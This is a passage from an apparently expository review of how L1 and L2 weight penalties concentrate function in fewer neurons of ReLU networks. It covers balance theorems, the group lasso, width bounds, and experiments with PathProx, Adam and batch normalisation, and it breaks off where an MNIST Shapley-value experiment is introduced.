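The last term is never negative, and it is zero when the two weights are the same size. For example, weights of 4 and 1 have a product of 4 and a penalty of 17, while weights of 2 and 2 have the same product and a penalty of 8. The smallest penalty for any given $\beta_i$ is therefore $2|\beta_i|$. This means that an L2 penalty on the weights acts as an L1 penalty on their products, and training the network is equivalent to solving the lasso.

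Halving both weights of a neuron cuts its contribution and its L2 penalty to a quarter. The penalty per unit of contribution therefore stays the same, whereas in linear regression it is lower for smaller contributions.

### The neural balance theorem

The same argument works for ReLU neurons because ReLU is homogeneous: $\phi(\gamma z) = \gamma\phi(z)$ for any $\gamma > 0$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\gamma$ multiplies its output by $\gamma$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\gamma$ cancels the change. The network computes exactly the same function, but the L2 cost of the neuron is now

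$$\gamma^2\|w\|^2 + \frac{\|v\|^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the list of incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $\|v\|$ is the length of the list of outgoing weights. Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\|v\|}{\|w\|}}, \qquad \text{with a lowest cost of } 2\|w\|\|v\|.$$

At this value of $\gamma$, the incoming and outgoing weights have equal lengths. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 6 and 8, which have a length of 10, and one outgoing weight of 2.5. Its L2 penalty is 106.25. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing weight makes both lengths 5 and reduces the penalty to 50.

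In a network that minimises the L2-penalised loss, every neuron with a homogeneous activation is balanced, because rescaling an unbalanced one would lower the penalty without changing the unpenalised loss. Parhi and Nowak call this the neural balance theorem, and it holds whatever the architecture around the neuron. They trace an early version to 1998, but it became well known only after researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

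The derivation above leaves biases out of the penalty. If the penalty includes them, a neuron's bias counts as one more incoming weight and the theorem still holds, as Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*.

### L2 becomes a penalty on whole neurons

In a network with one hidden layer, we can now replace each neuron's L2 cost with its lowest value:

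$$\lambda\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 + \|v_i\|^2\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad 2\lambda\sum_i \|w_i\|\|v_i\|.$$

Rescaling every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1 moves its whole strength into the outgoing weights. The penalty becomes

$$2\lambda\sum_i \|v_i\| \qquad \text{with } \|w_i\| = 1.$$

This is a group lasso, a version of the lasso that treats several weights as one unit. It does not square the lengths, so outgoing weights of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty rather than 25. Shenouda and colleagues show that the original problem and the group-lasso version are equivalent, because rescaling the neurons turns any solution of one into a solution of the other.

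A group lasso removes weights in groups. If strengthening a neuron from zero would lower the loss by less than $2\lambda$ per unit of outgoing length, all its outgoing weights go to zero together, and by balance so do its incoming weights. The penalty doesn't similarly remove individual connections from the neurons that stay on, because setting one small weight to zero hardly changes the length. L2 therefore tends to switch off whole neurons, while L1 can also switch off single connections within the neurons that remain.

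With several outputs, the group lasso penalty is also lower when outputs share a neuron than when each has its own. Through the group lasso, L2 on both layers can make a ReLU network sparse, which is the opposite of what linear regression suggests.

### Splitting a neuron into copies

Switching off unneeded neurons is different from removing duplicates. We can find out what a penalty does to duplicates by replacing one neuron with $k$ copies that together compute the same function as the original, and comparing the penalty before and after.

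A neuron with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 2 contributes $4x$ for a positive input $x$. If four equal copies replace it, each must contribute $x$. When the penalty covers both layers, it is smallest if each copy's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. When it covers only the outgoing weights, the copies can keep the incoming weight of 2 and have outgoing weights of 0.5.

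| Penalty | One neuron | Four copies | Change in cost with $k$ copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on both layers | $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ | $4 \times (1^2 + 1^2) = 8$ | None |
| L1 on both layers | $2 + 2 = 4$ | $4 \times (1 + 1) = 8$ | Multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$ |
| L2 on outgoing weights only | $2^2 = 4$ | $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ | Divided by $k$ |
| L1 on outgoing weights only | $2$ | $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ | None |

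An L2 penalty on both layers discourages unneeded features, but it does not depend on how many copies of a needed feature the network has. An L1 penalty on both layers discourages both unneeded features and extra copies of needed ones. An L2 penalty on outgoing weights alone favours spreading a feature over as many copies as possible. The claims "L2 concentrates function" and "L2 spreads function" are therefore too vague unless they specify which weights the penalty covers.

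All four rows follow from one rule. Let a neuron's strength be $s = |w||v|$, the size of its incoming weight times the size of its outgoing weight. If the cheapest way to reach strength $s$ costs an amount proportional to $s^p$, then $k$ copies of strength $s/k$ have a total cost proportional to

$$k\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^p = k^{1-p}s^p.$$

Copies have the same total penalty as a single neuron when $p = 1$, a larger one when $p$ is below 1, and a smaller one when $p$ is above 1. L2 on both layers gives a penalty of $2s$, so $p = 1$. L1 on both layers gives a penalty of at least $2\sqrt{s}$, by the same balancing argument, so $p = \tfrac12$. If the incoming weights stay fixed, an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights gives $p = 2$. This case is ordinary linear regression with the neurons' activations as inputs, so the L2 penalty shares weight among copies as it does in linear regression.

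The spreading result for outgoing weights holds only if the incoming weights are constrained. Otherwise, a ReLU network could reduce the penalty almost to zero without making any copies, by repeatedly doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights.

Activations with a limited range remove this loophole, because larger incoming weights cannot make up for ever smaller outgoing ones. *The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Gu and Ding, 2020) studies such activations with a limit on the L1 size of the outgoing weights. The part of its error bound that covers overfitting does not grow with the number of neurons. This fits the last row of the table, since splitting a neuron leaves the total L1 size of the outgoing weights unchanged. But we cannot infer from a bound on prediction error how many neurons the network ends up using.

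Real copies are rarely exact. Suppose two ReLU neurons with outgoing weights of the same sign are active on exactly the same training examples, but have somewhat different incoming weights. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) explains that one neuron can replace both without changing the outputs on those examples, and at a lower L2 cost. For one output, the merged neuron needs a product of outgoing and incoming weights equal to $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$, and the triangle inequality gives

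$$2\|v_1w_1 + v_2w_2\| \le 2\|v_1w_1\| + 2\|v_2w_2\|.$$

If the two products are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the total penalty is 14 for the separate neurons and 10 for the merged one. The two penalties are equal only when the neurons' incoming weights point in the same direction, as in the splitting test.

Merging near-copies reduces the L2 penalty only slightly, by about 0.4% for two equally strong neurons whose directions differ by 10 degrees. The network can also get the full reduction by turning both neurons to the same direction and keeping both. L2 therefore discourages differences between near-copies, but once those differences are gone, it does not favour removing either neuron.

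### How many neurons does an optimal solution need?

When L2 is applied to both layers, splitting a neuron into copies with smaller weights can leave the penalty unchanged. A wide network can therefore have many optimal solutions that compute the same function with different numbers of neurons, so mathematicians have asked how few neurons an optimal solution can have.

For one hidden layer and one output, the limit depends on the number of training examples, $M$. To see why, write neuron $i$'s contributions to the $M$ training outputs as a list $a_i$, scaled to a strength of 1. The network's outputs are $\sum_i s_i a_i$, and its L2 cost is $2\lambda\sum_i s_i$. If more than $M$ neurons are active, their lists can't all be independent, so there are numbers $c_i$, not all zero, for which

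$$\sum_i c_i a_i = 0.$$

Changing each strength from $s_i$ to $s_i + tc_i$ leaves every training output the same and changes the penalty by $2\lambda t\sum_i c_i$. If the solution is optimal, $\sum_i c_i$ must be zero, because otherwise a small positive or negative $t$ would lower the penalty. We can therefore increase $t$ without changing the training outputs or the penalty until some neuron's strength reaches zero. Removing that neuron and repeating the process eventually leaves at most $M$ neurons.

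Published bounds vary with the details of the network:

- Parhi and Nowak report a bound of fewer than $M$ neurons for one hidden layer and one output, when the network also has a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output that avoids the hidden layer.
- With several outputs, Shenouda and colleagues proved that the smaller of $M^2$ and $M$ times the number of outputs is enough.
- For deep networks with several layers of homogeneous neurons, Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, proved that $M(M+1)$ neurons per hidden layer are enough.

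These bounds do not depend on the width of the network, but they are very loose. A network with one output and 60,000 training examples might need up to about 60,000 neurons, so the bound places no restriction on a layer of 200. The bounds also do not imply that every optimal solution has few neurons. The argument above turns larger optimal solutions into smaller ones without changing the objective, and reversing its steps recovers the larger ones.

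Jacot and colleagues describe how the lowest possible L2-penalised loss plateaus as the hidden layers widen. The loss can fall but never rise, since the extra neurons can always have weights of zero. It stops falling at some width of at most $M(M+1)$ neurons per layer. This width is the number of neurons that the function needs.

How early the plateau starts depends on the data. Jacot and colleagues constructed a task that needs at least $M^2/4$ neurons when the penalty is weak. The task's $M$ training examples fall into two equal groups, and the target output links every example to every example in the other group. The optimal network needs a separate neuron for each link. With 100 examples, that is 2,500 neurons, so even an optimal L2 solution can have far more neurons than training examples.

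Jacot and colleagues trained networks of different widths on two ordinary tasks, one with 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and the other with 1,000 artificial examples labelled by another network. In both cases the plateau seemed to start at a width of about 10, far below the upper bound of about a million. A plateau around 10 makes sense for the artificial examples, because the network that labelled them had hidden layers of that width.

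A plateau can come early even when many neurons are active. Suppose a task needs 10 equally important features and the layer has 1,000 neurons. The network could use 10 neurons and leave 990 idle, or give each feature 100 equal copies. Both have the same L2 penalty, but the effective number of neurons is 10 in the first case ($D = 1/3$) and 1,000 in the second ($D = 1$). L2 on both layers penalises features but does not determine how many neurons each feature is spread over.

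Jacot and colleagues also used L2 to train a network with 50 neurons in each hidden layer on images of the digits 7, 8 and 9. When they plotted the neurons in a two-dimensional view, the neurons lined up along three rays from the origin. Neurons on the same ray have proportional activity, so one neuron could replace each group. In this small example, L2 training produced a few features with many copies of each.

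### Penalties that also discourage copies

An L2 penalty on both layers can be the same for different functions as well as for copies. Parhi and Nowak show that, with one input and unpenalised biases, the sum of the neurons' strengths equals the total change in slope along the function's graph. Each ReLU neuron adds one bend to the graph, and its strength is the size of that bend.

Take five data points: $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,6)$. Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a bend of size 1 at each of the three middle points. But other graphs also go through all five points:

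| Graph | Sizes of bends | Sum of strengths ($p = 1$) | Sum of square roots ($p = \tfrac12$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between points | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two equal bends | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 2.45 |
| Two unequal bends | 1, 2 | 3 | 2.41 |

The slope rises from 0 to 3 in every case, so the L2 penalty is the same for all of them. It would also be the same for a smooth-looking curve made of hundreds of tiny bends. Unlike copies, these neurons switch on at different inputs, so merging neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs would not reduce their number.

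Penalising the biases can break this tie. A bend of size $c$ at position $t$ then has strength $|c|\sqrt{1+t^2}$, so the total is 6.81 for the straight lines and 6.77 for two equal bends. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a result by Boursier and Flammarion for networks with one input, penalised biases and an unpenalised skip connection. They showed that only one function fits the data exactly with the smallest penalty, and that it needs at most $M-1$ neurons. Splitting a neuron into exact copies still leaves the penalty unchanged, because the penalty treats each copy's bias like its incoming weights.

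A value of $p$ below 1 makes both copies and unnecessary bends more expensive. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓp-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and one output. With one input, they looked for networks that fit every training example exactly while minimising

$$\sum_i |w_iv_i|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

They proved that if there is a free skip connection, every solution has at most $M - 2$ active neurons. For $p = 1$, some solutions meet this limit, but others have arbitrarily many neurons. Each dataset also has a threshold $p^*$, and any $p$ below it gives a solution with the fewest possible neurons.

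The proof works because the penalty is concave (it curves downwards) when $p$ is below 1. Moving strength from one bend to another may raise the penalty at first, but the penalty can't be lowest in the middle of the range. In the table, for example, two unequal bends have a lower penalty than two equal ones. The solutions with the lowest penalty are therefore at the corners of the set of possible solutions, where many of the possible neurons have a strength of zero.

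With one input, this result also applies to an ordinary L1 penalty on both layers, because the splitting test showed that this penalty has the same effect as $p = \tfrac12$ if the biases and the skip connection are unpenalised. The best exact fit therefore has at most $M - 2$ neurons. It may not have the fewest possible, because $\tfrac12$ could be above $p^*$ for that dataset.

With more than one input, Nakhleh and Nowak apply the exponent $p$ to the product of each incoming weight and the neuron's outgoing weight. Solutions have at most $M$ active neurons, and a small enough $p$ minimises the number of non-zero incoming weights and biases rather than the number of neurons. An L1 penalty on both layers is no longer equivalent to this penalty, because it sums the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights before the square root is taken.

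Nakhleh and Nowak have no efficient way to calculate $p^*$, so a user can't easily tell whether a given $p$ is small enough. In their tests on two synthetic datasets, networks trained with $p = 0.4$ were the sparsest. On the one-input dataset, these networks also found the solution with the fewest neurons. These results support the theory, but the networks had only one hidden layer and the tasks were simple.

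### What depth changes

Depth can turn L2 itself into a penalty with $p$ below 1. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, studied networks made of many separate ReLU subnetworks, each with $L$ layers of weights, whose outputs are added together at the end. The balancing argument now applies across all $L$ layers. If the sizes of a subnetwork's layers multiply to give a total strength $s$, its lowest L2 cost is

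$$L\,s^{2/L},$$

so $p = 2/L$. With two layers this is the familiar $2s$, and copies cost nothing extra. With four layers, $p$ is $\tfrac12$, and replacing one subnetwork with four weaker copies doubles the L2 cost. With ten layers, it multiplies the cost by about 3.

This increase in the L2 penalty applies to copying a whole subnetwork, not a single neuron. We can split a neuron in any layer of a deep ReLU network into $k$ copies without changing the penalty, by dividing its incoming and outgoing weights by $\sqrt{k}$. Whether copying increases the penalty therefore depends on how the copies are connected.

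A chain of two neurons shows the difference. It has three weights, all equal to 1, so it passes on a positive input unchanged at an L2 cost of 3. Now double the number of neurons:

| Arrangement | L2 cost |
|---|---|
| One chain | 3 |
| Two separate chains, each supplying half the output | 3.78 |
| Two neurons in each layer, with every neuron connected to both in the next | 3 |

In the last arrangement, the first and last layers each have two weights of $1/\sqrt2$, and the middle layer has four weights of $\tfrac12$. The squared weights add up to 1 in every layer, as in the single chain. L2 in a deep network therefore discourages separate backup pathways, but not copies that pool their signals at every layer.

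Without ReLU, L2 concentrates a function in a few directions of activation space rather than in a few neurons. In a deep linear network, neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged, so the layers multiply into a single matrix. Jacot and colleagues note that, with $L$ layers, L2 on the weights amounts to a penalty with $p = 2/L$ on that matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each of a set of independent directions. Deeper linear networks therefore tend more strongly to use only a few directions.

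But rotating the activity of a hidden layer, and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights, changes neither the function nor the L2 penalty, so a direction can lie along one neuron or be spread over a hundred. Defilippis and colleagues showed that L2 also acts as an L1 penalty on the strengths of directions in a network whose neurons square their inputs and have fixed outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, such a rotation generally does change the function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the rotation would change which neurons it sets to zero.

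### Assumptions behind the theory

Most of these results require homogeneous activations, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. ReLU is homogeneous, and so is leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. A sigmoid is not homogeneous, because it squeezes every number into a fixed range. Rescaling a sigmoid neuron's weights changes the function, so the balancing argument fails, and Parhi and Nowak state that the sparsity effect of L2 does not carry over to such activations. GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, behaves like ReLU for large inputs but is not homogeneous near zero, so the theory applies to it only approximately.

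Neurons must be balanced at any local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the cost, because slightly rescaling an unbalanced neuron would lower it. The width bounds for one hidden layer apply to a global optimum, a set of weights that no other set can beat. Training may not find one, depending on the optimiser and on features such as batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity. Jacot and colleagues could not guarantee that their own training runs came close to a global optimum. On the artificial data, they trained three networks at each width and kept the best, and some of the others finished above the plateau even when they were wide.

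## Does training reach the concentrated solutions that theory predicts?

Training often doesn't reach the concentrated solutions that theory predicts. Gradient descent with an L2 penalty tends to leave every neuron active, even when a solution with far fewer active neurons would have an equal or lower penalised loss. Adam with an L2 penalty can switch off most of a layer, but how many neurons it switches off depends on details that are not part of the theory, such as batch size.

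### How long gradient descent takes

According to the neural balance theorem, training with L2 should end with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal in length. Without a penalty, training with very small steps keeps the difference between their squared lengths, $\|w\|^2 - \|v\|^2$, fixed for every ReLU neuron, so it reaches this balance only if it starts balanced. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) builds on this known conservation law and proves that such training also cannot completely disconnect a neuron in finite time.

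An L2 penalty breaks the conservation law. The loss still has no effect on the difference, but the penalty shrinks it at a steady rate, so after $t$ small steps

$$\|w_t\|^2 - \|v_t\|^2 = e^{-4\eta\lambda t}\big(\|w_0\|^2 - \|v_0\|^2\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.0001, the difference halves about every 17,000 steps. A long run therefore ends with nearly balanced neurons, but a short run or one with a weaker penalty may not.

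Switching off a neuron can take much longer. Suppose that a balanced neuron with one output lowers the loss by $G$ per unit of strength, which is less than its penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit, so it should disappear. If $a$ is the length of its weights on each side, each step of gradient descent does this:

$$a \leftarrow \big(1 - \eta(2\lambda - G)\big)\,a.$$

The weights shrink by a fixed proportion at each step, so they approach zero without reaching it. With the same settings, the weights of a useless neuron halve every 35,000 steps. If the neuron's benefit offsets 90% of its penalty, they take about 350,000 steps to halve. Momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, can speed up the shrinking roughly tenfold, but most training runs reduce the step size as they go, which slows it down again.

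### PathProx

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, designed an algorithm that can reach zero exactly. It works on the group lasso version of the problem. After each gradient step, PathProx rescales a neuron's incoming weights to length 1, then shortens its outgoing weights by a fixed amount:

$$v \leftarrow \max\left(1 - \frac{2\eta\lambda}{\|v\|},\; 0\right)v.$$

If the vector of outgoing weights is shorter than $2\eta\lambda$, all of the weights become zero together. With the settings above, a useless neuron of strength 1 disappears after 50,000 steps. Gradient descent on the ordinary L2 penalty would need about 290,000 steps just to bring its strength below 0.00001, the threshold Yang and colleagues used to count a neuron as inactive in one of their experiments.

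Yang and colleagues compared PathProx with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. They trained the SGD networks with weight decay and chose each method's settings by accuracy, not by how many units it switched off.

| Network and dataset | Active units, SGD | Active units, PathProx | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, PathProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
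| Small network, 1,000 MNIST digits | 100% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Six-layer network, all of MNIST | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 48.3% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG19, SVHN house numbers | 100% | 44.0% | 94.7% | 95.5% |

SGD kept all the units in the VGG19 image classifiers, even though half were unnecessary. In a separate MNIST experiment with a range of penalty strengths, SGD with weight decay never produced a solution with fewer than 64% of its units active, while PathProx did.

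The step that sets weights to zero seems to be responsible. When Yang and colleagues ran SGD on the group lasso version of the problem, the penalised loss fell no faster than it did using SGD with ordinary weight decay. Rescaling the incoming weights to length 1 without the zeroing step also left every unit active.

A layer with every unit active could still be optimal, because an L2 penalty on both layers is the same whether one unit computes a feature or several identical units share it. The percentages alone therefore don't prove that SGD missed the optimum. PathProx reduced the penalised loss faster, which is better evidence. But PathProx isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum either, because its convergence proof covers only stationary points, where the slope is zero.

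### Inactive filters under Adam

In 2018, two groups reported that Adam with an L2 penalty switched off many neurons without any special algorithm. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The network used ReLU and batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's output to a value $\hat{x}$ with mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift:

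$$y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta.$$

Mehta and colleagues counted a filter as inactive if the size of $\gamma$ was below 0.001. Setting those filters to zero did not change the test error, and counting filters that never responded to any training image gave similar results.

They also compared two ways of applying the penalty. With L2, they added 0.0001 times each weight to its gradient before Adam rescaled the gradient. With weight decay, they shrank each weight by 0.01% after the gradient step, as in AdamW, a variant of Adam.

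| Optimiser and penalty | Inactive filters, CIFAR-10 | Inactive filters, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 | 0% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD with weight decay | 0% | 0% | 37.7% |
| Adam without a penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam with weight decay | 40% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam with L2 | 70% | 47% | 36.6% |

The penalty was necessary, and a stronger one made more filters inactive. With Adam on CIFAR-100, an L2 penalty ten times weaker left 5% of filters inactive, and one ten times stronger left 76%. SGD could also make filters inactive, but only with a large loss of accuracy. It needed a penalty ten times stronger to make 23% of filters inactive, and test error rose from 37.4% to 47.1%.

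### Why Adam switches off more neurons

Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, explain the effect by how fast weights decay. When a ReLU neuron is off for every example in a batch, the loss gives its incoming weights no gradient, so only the penalty acts on them. SGD then shrinks each weight by a small fixed proportion per step. Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size. Once only the penalty is left, the gradient and its typical size are both proportional to the penalty strength $\lambda$, which cancels out, so even a weak penalty produces steps of nearly full size. These steps stay about the same size as the weight shrinks, so each one removes a larger share of the weight.

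Yaguchi and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to shrink such a weight to a small size $\delta$ grows like $\log(1/\delta)$ for SGD with momentum, but only like $\log\log(1/\delta)$ for Adam. Reaching $10^{-8}$ instead of $10^{-4}$ therefore takes SGD twice as many steps, but adds only a fixed number to Adam's. The proof assumes that the loss gradient is exactly zero, and it applies until the weight starts to oscillate around zero. In their experiments, though, filters that were still occasionally active also decayed quickly under Adam.

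Speed can't be the whole explanation for the results of Mehta and colleagues. At their settings, a filter that received no gradient from the loss would halve in scale about every 6,900 steps under SGD. The first stage of training lasted more than 300,000 steps, enough for 45 halvings, yet SGD left no filters inactive. The filters must have kept receiving gradients from the loss.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that Adam also learns more selective filters, which respond to fewer images. If $\gamma$ is positive, a filter passes a signal through ReLU only when $\hat{x}$ exceeds $-\beta/\gamma$. In the later layers they examined, Adam learned negative values of $\beta$ for every filter, while SGD learned some positive ones. If $\hat{x}$ follows a standard normal distribution, a filter with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -2$ is active only about 2% of the time. The loss can strengthen the filter only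 when it is active, but the penalty shrinks it at every step. This would explain why Adam switched off filters even with weight decay, which Adam does not rescale. It remained unclear why Adam learns more selective filters.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, 41% of filters became inactive with leaky ReLU, compared with 47% with ReLU, even though leaky ReLU never completely blocks the gradient. It multiplied negative inputs by 0.01, so a filter on the negative side received only a hundredth of the usual gradient. Reducing the learning rate of $\gamma$ tenfold helped more, lowering the figure to 33%. Yaguchi and colleagues found, however, that larger negative slopes protected weights from decaying.

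The effect can also occur with an activation that is smooth at zero. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, Yaguchi and colleagues found that 70% of neurons had incoming weights of almost zero with ReLU and 77% with ELU, a smoother activation that flattens out for negative inputs. The figure was 1.7% for tanh and zero for the sigmoid.

### AdamW has a different target

Adam with L2 and SGD with L2 share the same stationary points, because both stop only where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. They can still end up at different ones. AdamW has other stopping points altogether. Let $\bar{g}_j$ be the average loss gradient for weight $\theta_j$, let $r_j$ be the recent typical size of that gradient, and suppose that weight decay removes a share $\kappa$ of the weight at each step. Treating $r_j$ as constant, the two methods stop where

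$$\text{L2:}\quad \bar{g}_j = -2\lambda\theta_j \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW:}\quad \bar{g}_j = -\frac{\kappa r_j}{\eta}\theta_j.$$

AdamW therefore behaves like an L2 penalty whose strength varies by weight and is weakest where gradients are small or rare. These weights often belong to selective neurons, which L2 with Adam tends to remove. The group lasso equivalence assumes the same penalty strength for every weight, so it doesn't apply directly to AdamW, however long training lasts.

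Measurements for AdamW and related optimisers conflict. On CIFAR-10, Yaguchi and colleagues could remove 53% of the parameters after training with Adam but none after AdamW, whereas Mehta and colleagues found 40% of filters inactive with Adam and separate weight decay. Results also differ for AMSGrad, a version of Adam that prevents small recent gradients from leading to large steps by dividing by the largest past average of the squared gradients. Yaguchi and colleagues again found nothing to remove, but Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019), in *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported 47% of filters inactive on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100.

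The two groups used different networks, settings and definitions of "zero". Yaguchi and colleagues recommend a threshold as low as $10^{-15}$ on the length of a neuron's incoming weights, which is far stricter than the other group's threshold of 0.001 on the scale $\gamma$. A quantity that starts at 1 and decays by a fixed proportion takes five times as long to reach $10^{-15}$ as to reach 0.001. Some neurons that counted as inactive under the 0.001 threshold could therefore have counted as active under the stricter one, because their weights were still shrinking.

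### What batch normalisation changes

Batch normalisation undermines the balancing argument. Doubling all the weights into a filter doubles its raw output, but the normalisation step cancels the change, so the outgoing weights don't have to shrink to compensate as they would in an ordinary ReLU neuron. An L2 penalty can therefore keep shrinking the incoming weights with almost no effect on the loss, and their size no longer indicates how much the filter contributes.

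The filter's strength now depends on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the penalty covers them and no further normalisation follows, they play the role of the incoming weights. Doubling $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and halving the outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so L2 still acts as a penalty on whole filters. When another normalised layer follows, its incoming weights can also shrink without changing the function, and the theory in the previous section gives no clear prediction.

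Neurons can switch off without batch normalisation. In the MNIST experiment, Yaguchi and colleagues found that Adam with L2 removed 82% of the neurons without batch normalisation and 70% with it. Penalising the batch normalisation scales, $\gamma$, is another way to remove filters. Network Slimming, a method from Liu and colleagues, does this with an explicit sparsity penalty. Mehta and colleagues compared its published results with their own for VGG19 on CIFAR-100. Adam with ordinary L2 removed 75% of the filters with a test error of 29.9%, while Network Slimming removed 50% with a test error of 26.7%.

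### Inactive neurons don't prove that training found the optimum

With Adam and L2 on MNIST, Yaguchi and colleagues found a plateau similar to the one that Jacot and colleagues describe:

| Hidden neurons at the start | Neurons left after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 97.46% |
| 100 | 100 | 98.17% |
| 500 | 291 | 98.48% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 98.43% |
| 2,000 | 288 | 98.45% |

The number of neurons left levels off at about 300, and accuracy levels off too. We would expect this if training removed unneeded neurons. But 300 may not be the minimum, because some of the remaining neurons could be copies of one another.

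Batch size is a problem for the idea that Adam simply finds the optimum. Changing it changes how noisy each step is, but not the loss or the penalty being minimised. Mehta and colleagues kept the number of steps the same and trained their network on CIFAR-100 with different batch sizes:

| Batch size | Inactive filters | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 0.69 | 35.2% |
| 40 | 46% | 0.10 | 36.6% |
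| 80 | 35% | 0.02 | 41.1% |
| 160 | 29% | 0.01 | 44.3% |

The training losses are far apart, so these networks learned different functions, not the same function with different numbers of copies, and they can't all have been close to the same optimum. Selectivity explains the trend better. If a filter responds to 1% of images, the chance that a batch contains at least one of them is 18% for a batch of 20 and 80% for a batch of 160. Larger batches therefore give selective filters more regular support from the loss.

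The share of inactive filters also depends on the task. With Adam and the same L2 strength, it fell in the seven-layer network from 70% on CIFAR-10 to 47% on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In VGG16, a related but larger classifier, it was about 7% on ImageNet. This could be because harder tasks need more features, as the theory would allow, or because fewer filters are selective enough to become inactive, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

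### Does L1 remove whole neurons?

Under plain SGD, an L1 penalty shrinks a useless weight by a fixed amount at each step, so the weight gets close to zero after a predictable time and then jitters around it. Nurisso and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden neurons on breast tumour data. Training with L2 or with no penalty left all 20 active. A penalty designed to disconnect neurons disconnected about 18, and L1 disconnected roughly as many.

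This could have been a side effect of removing many individual weights, since a neuron is disconnected if it happens to lose all its weights. To test this, Nurisso and colleagues measured the share of weights that L1 had removed, counting a weight as removed if its size was below 0.001. As a null model, they calculated how many neurons would be disconnected if the same share of weights were removed independently at random.

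Suppose each of 20 neurons has 30 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and training removes 95% of all the weights. A given neuron would lose all 31 with probability

$$0.95^{31} \approx 0.20,$$

so chance would disconnect about four neurons. To disconnect 18, training would have to remove about 99.7% of the weights. Nurisso and colleagues concluded from their version of this comparison that scattered removal alone could not explain the loss of neurons under L1.

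A neuron's weights should disappear together because once its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the loss, and nothing stops the penalty from removing them too. The test rules out independent removal but not this sequence, and it doesn't show that L1 found the smallest possible network. L1 also removed individual connections from the neurons that stayed active, while the purpose-built penalty mostly kept them. In further tests on features extracted from photographs, L1 removed 80% to 90% of neurons without a significant loss of accuracy.

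Some reports of dead neurons under "L1" concern a penalty on activations, not weights. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, studied a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct another network's activity with only a few neurons active at a time. Their L1 penalty applies to the activations of these neurons, so a neuron adds to it only when it fires. Of 8,192 neurons, 41.7% were dead after training on dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes, and 90.6% after training on Shapes3D, a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes. When they kept only the 50 strongest activations, with no L1 penalty at that stage, 34.4% of neurons were dead on dSprites and 62.7% on Shapes3D.

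More neurons were dead with the more complex images, the reverse of the trend Mehta and colleagues found with L2 on the weights. Roy and colleagues also counted a neuron as dead if it fired on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs, so some of these neurons may have been responding to rare features.

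## How do L1, L2 and no penalty compare as a small network widens?

Both L1 and L2 penalties concentrated function in a minority of neurons when Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Networks without a penalty distributed function more evenly. The experiment is good evidence that penalties concentrate function at a given width, but weaker evidence that wider networks rely on fewer neurons or that networks without a penalty are more robust.

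### The MNIST experiment

Dixit and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to classify 28-by-28-pixel MNIST images as one of ten digits. They varied the hidden layer's width from 5 to 200 neurons, used L1, L2 or no penalty, and repeated each set-up ten times. They then calculated every neuron's Shapley value for overall accuracy and for accuracy on each digit.

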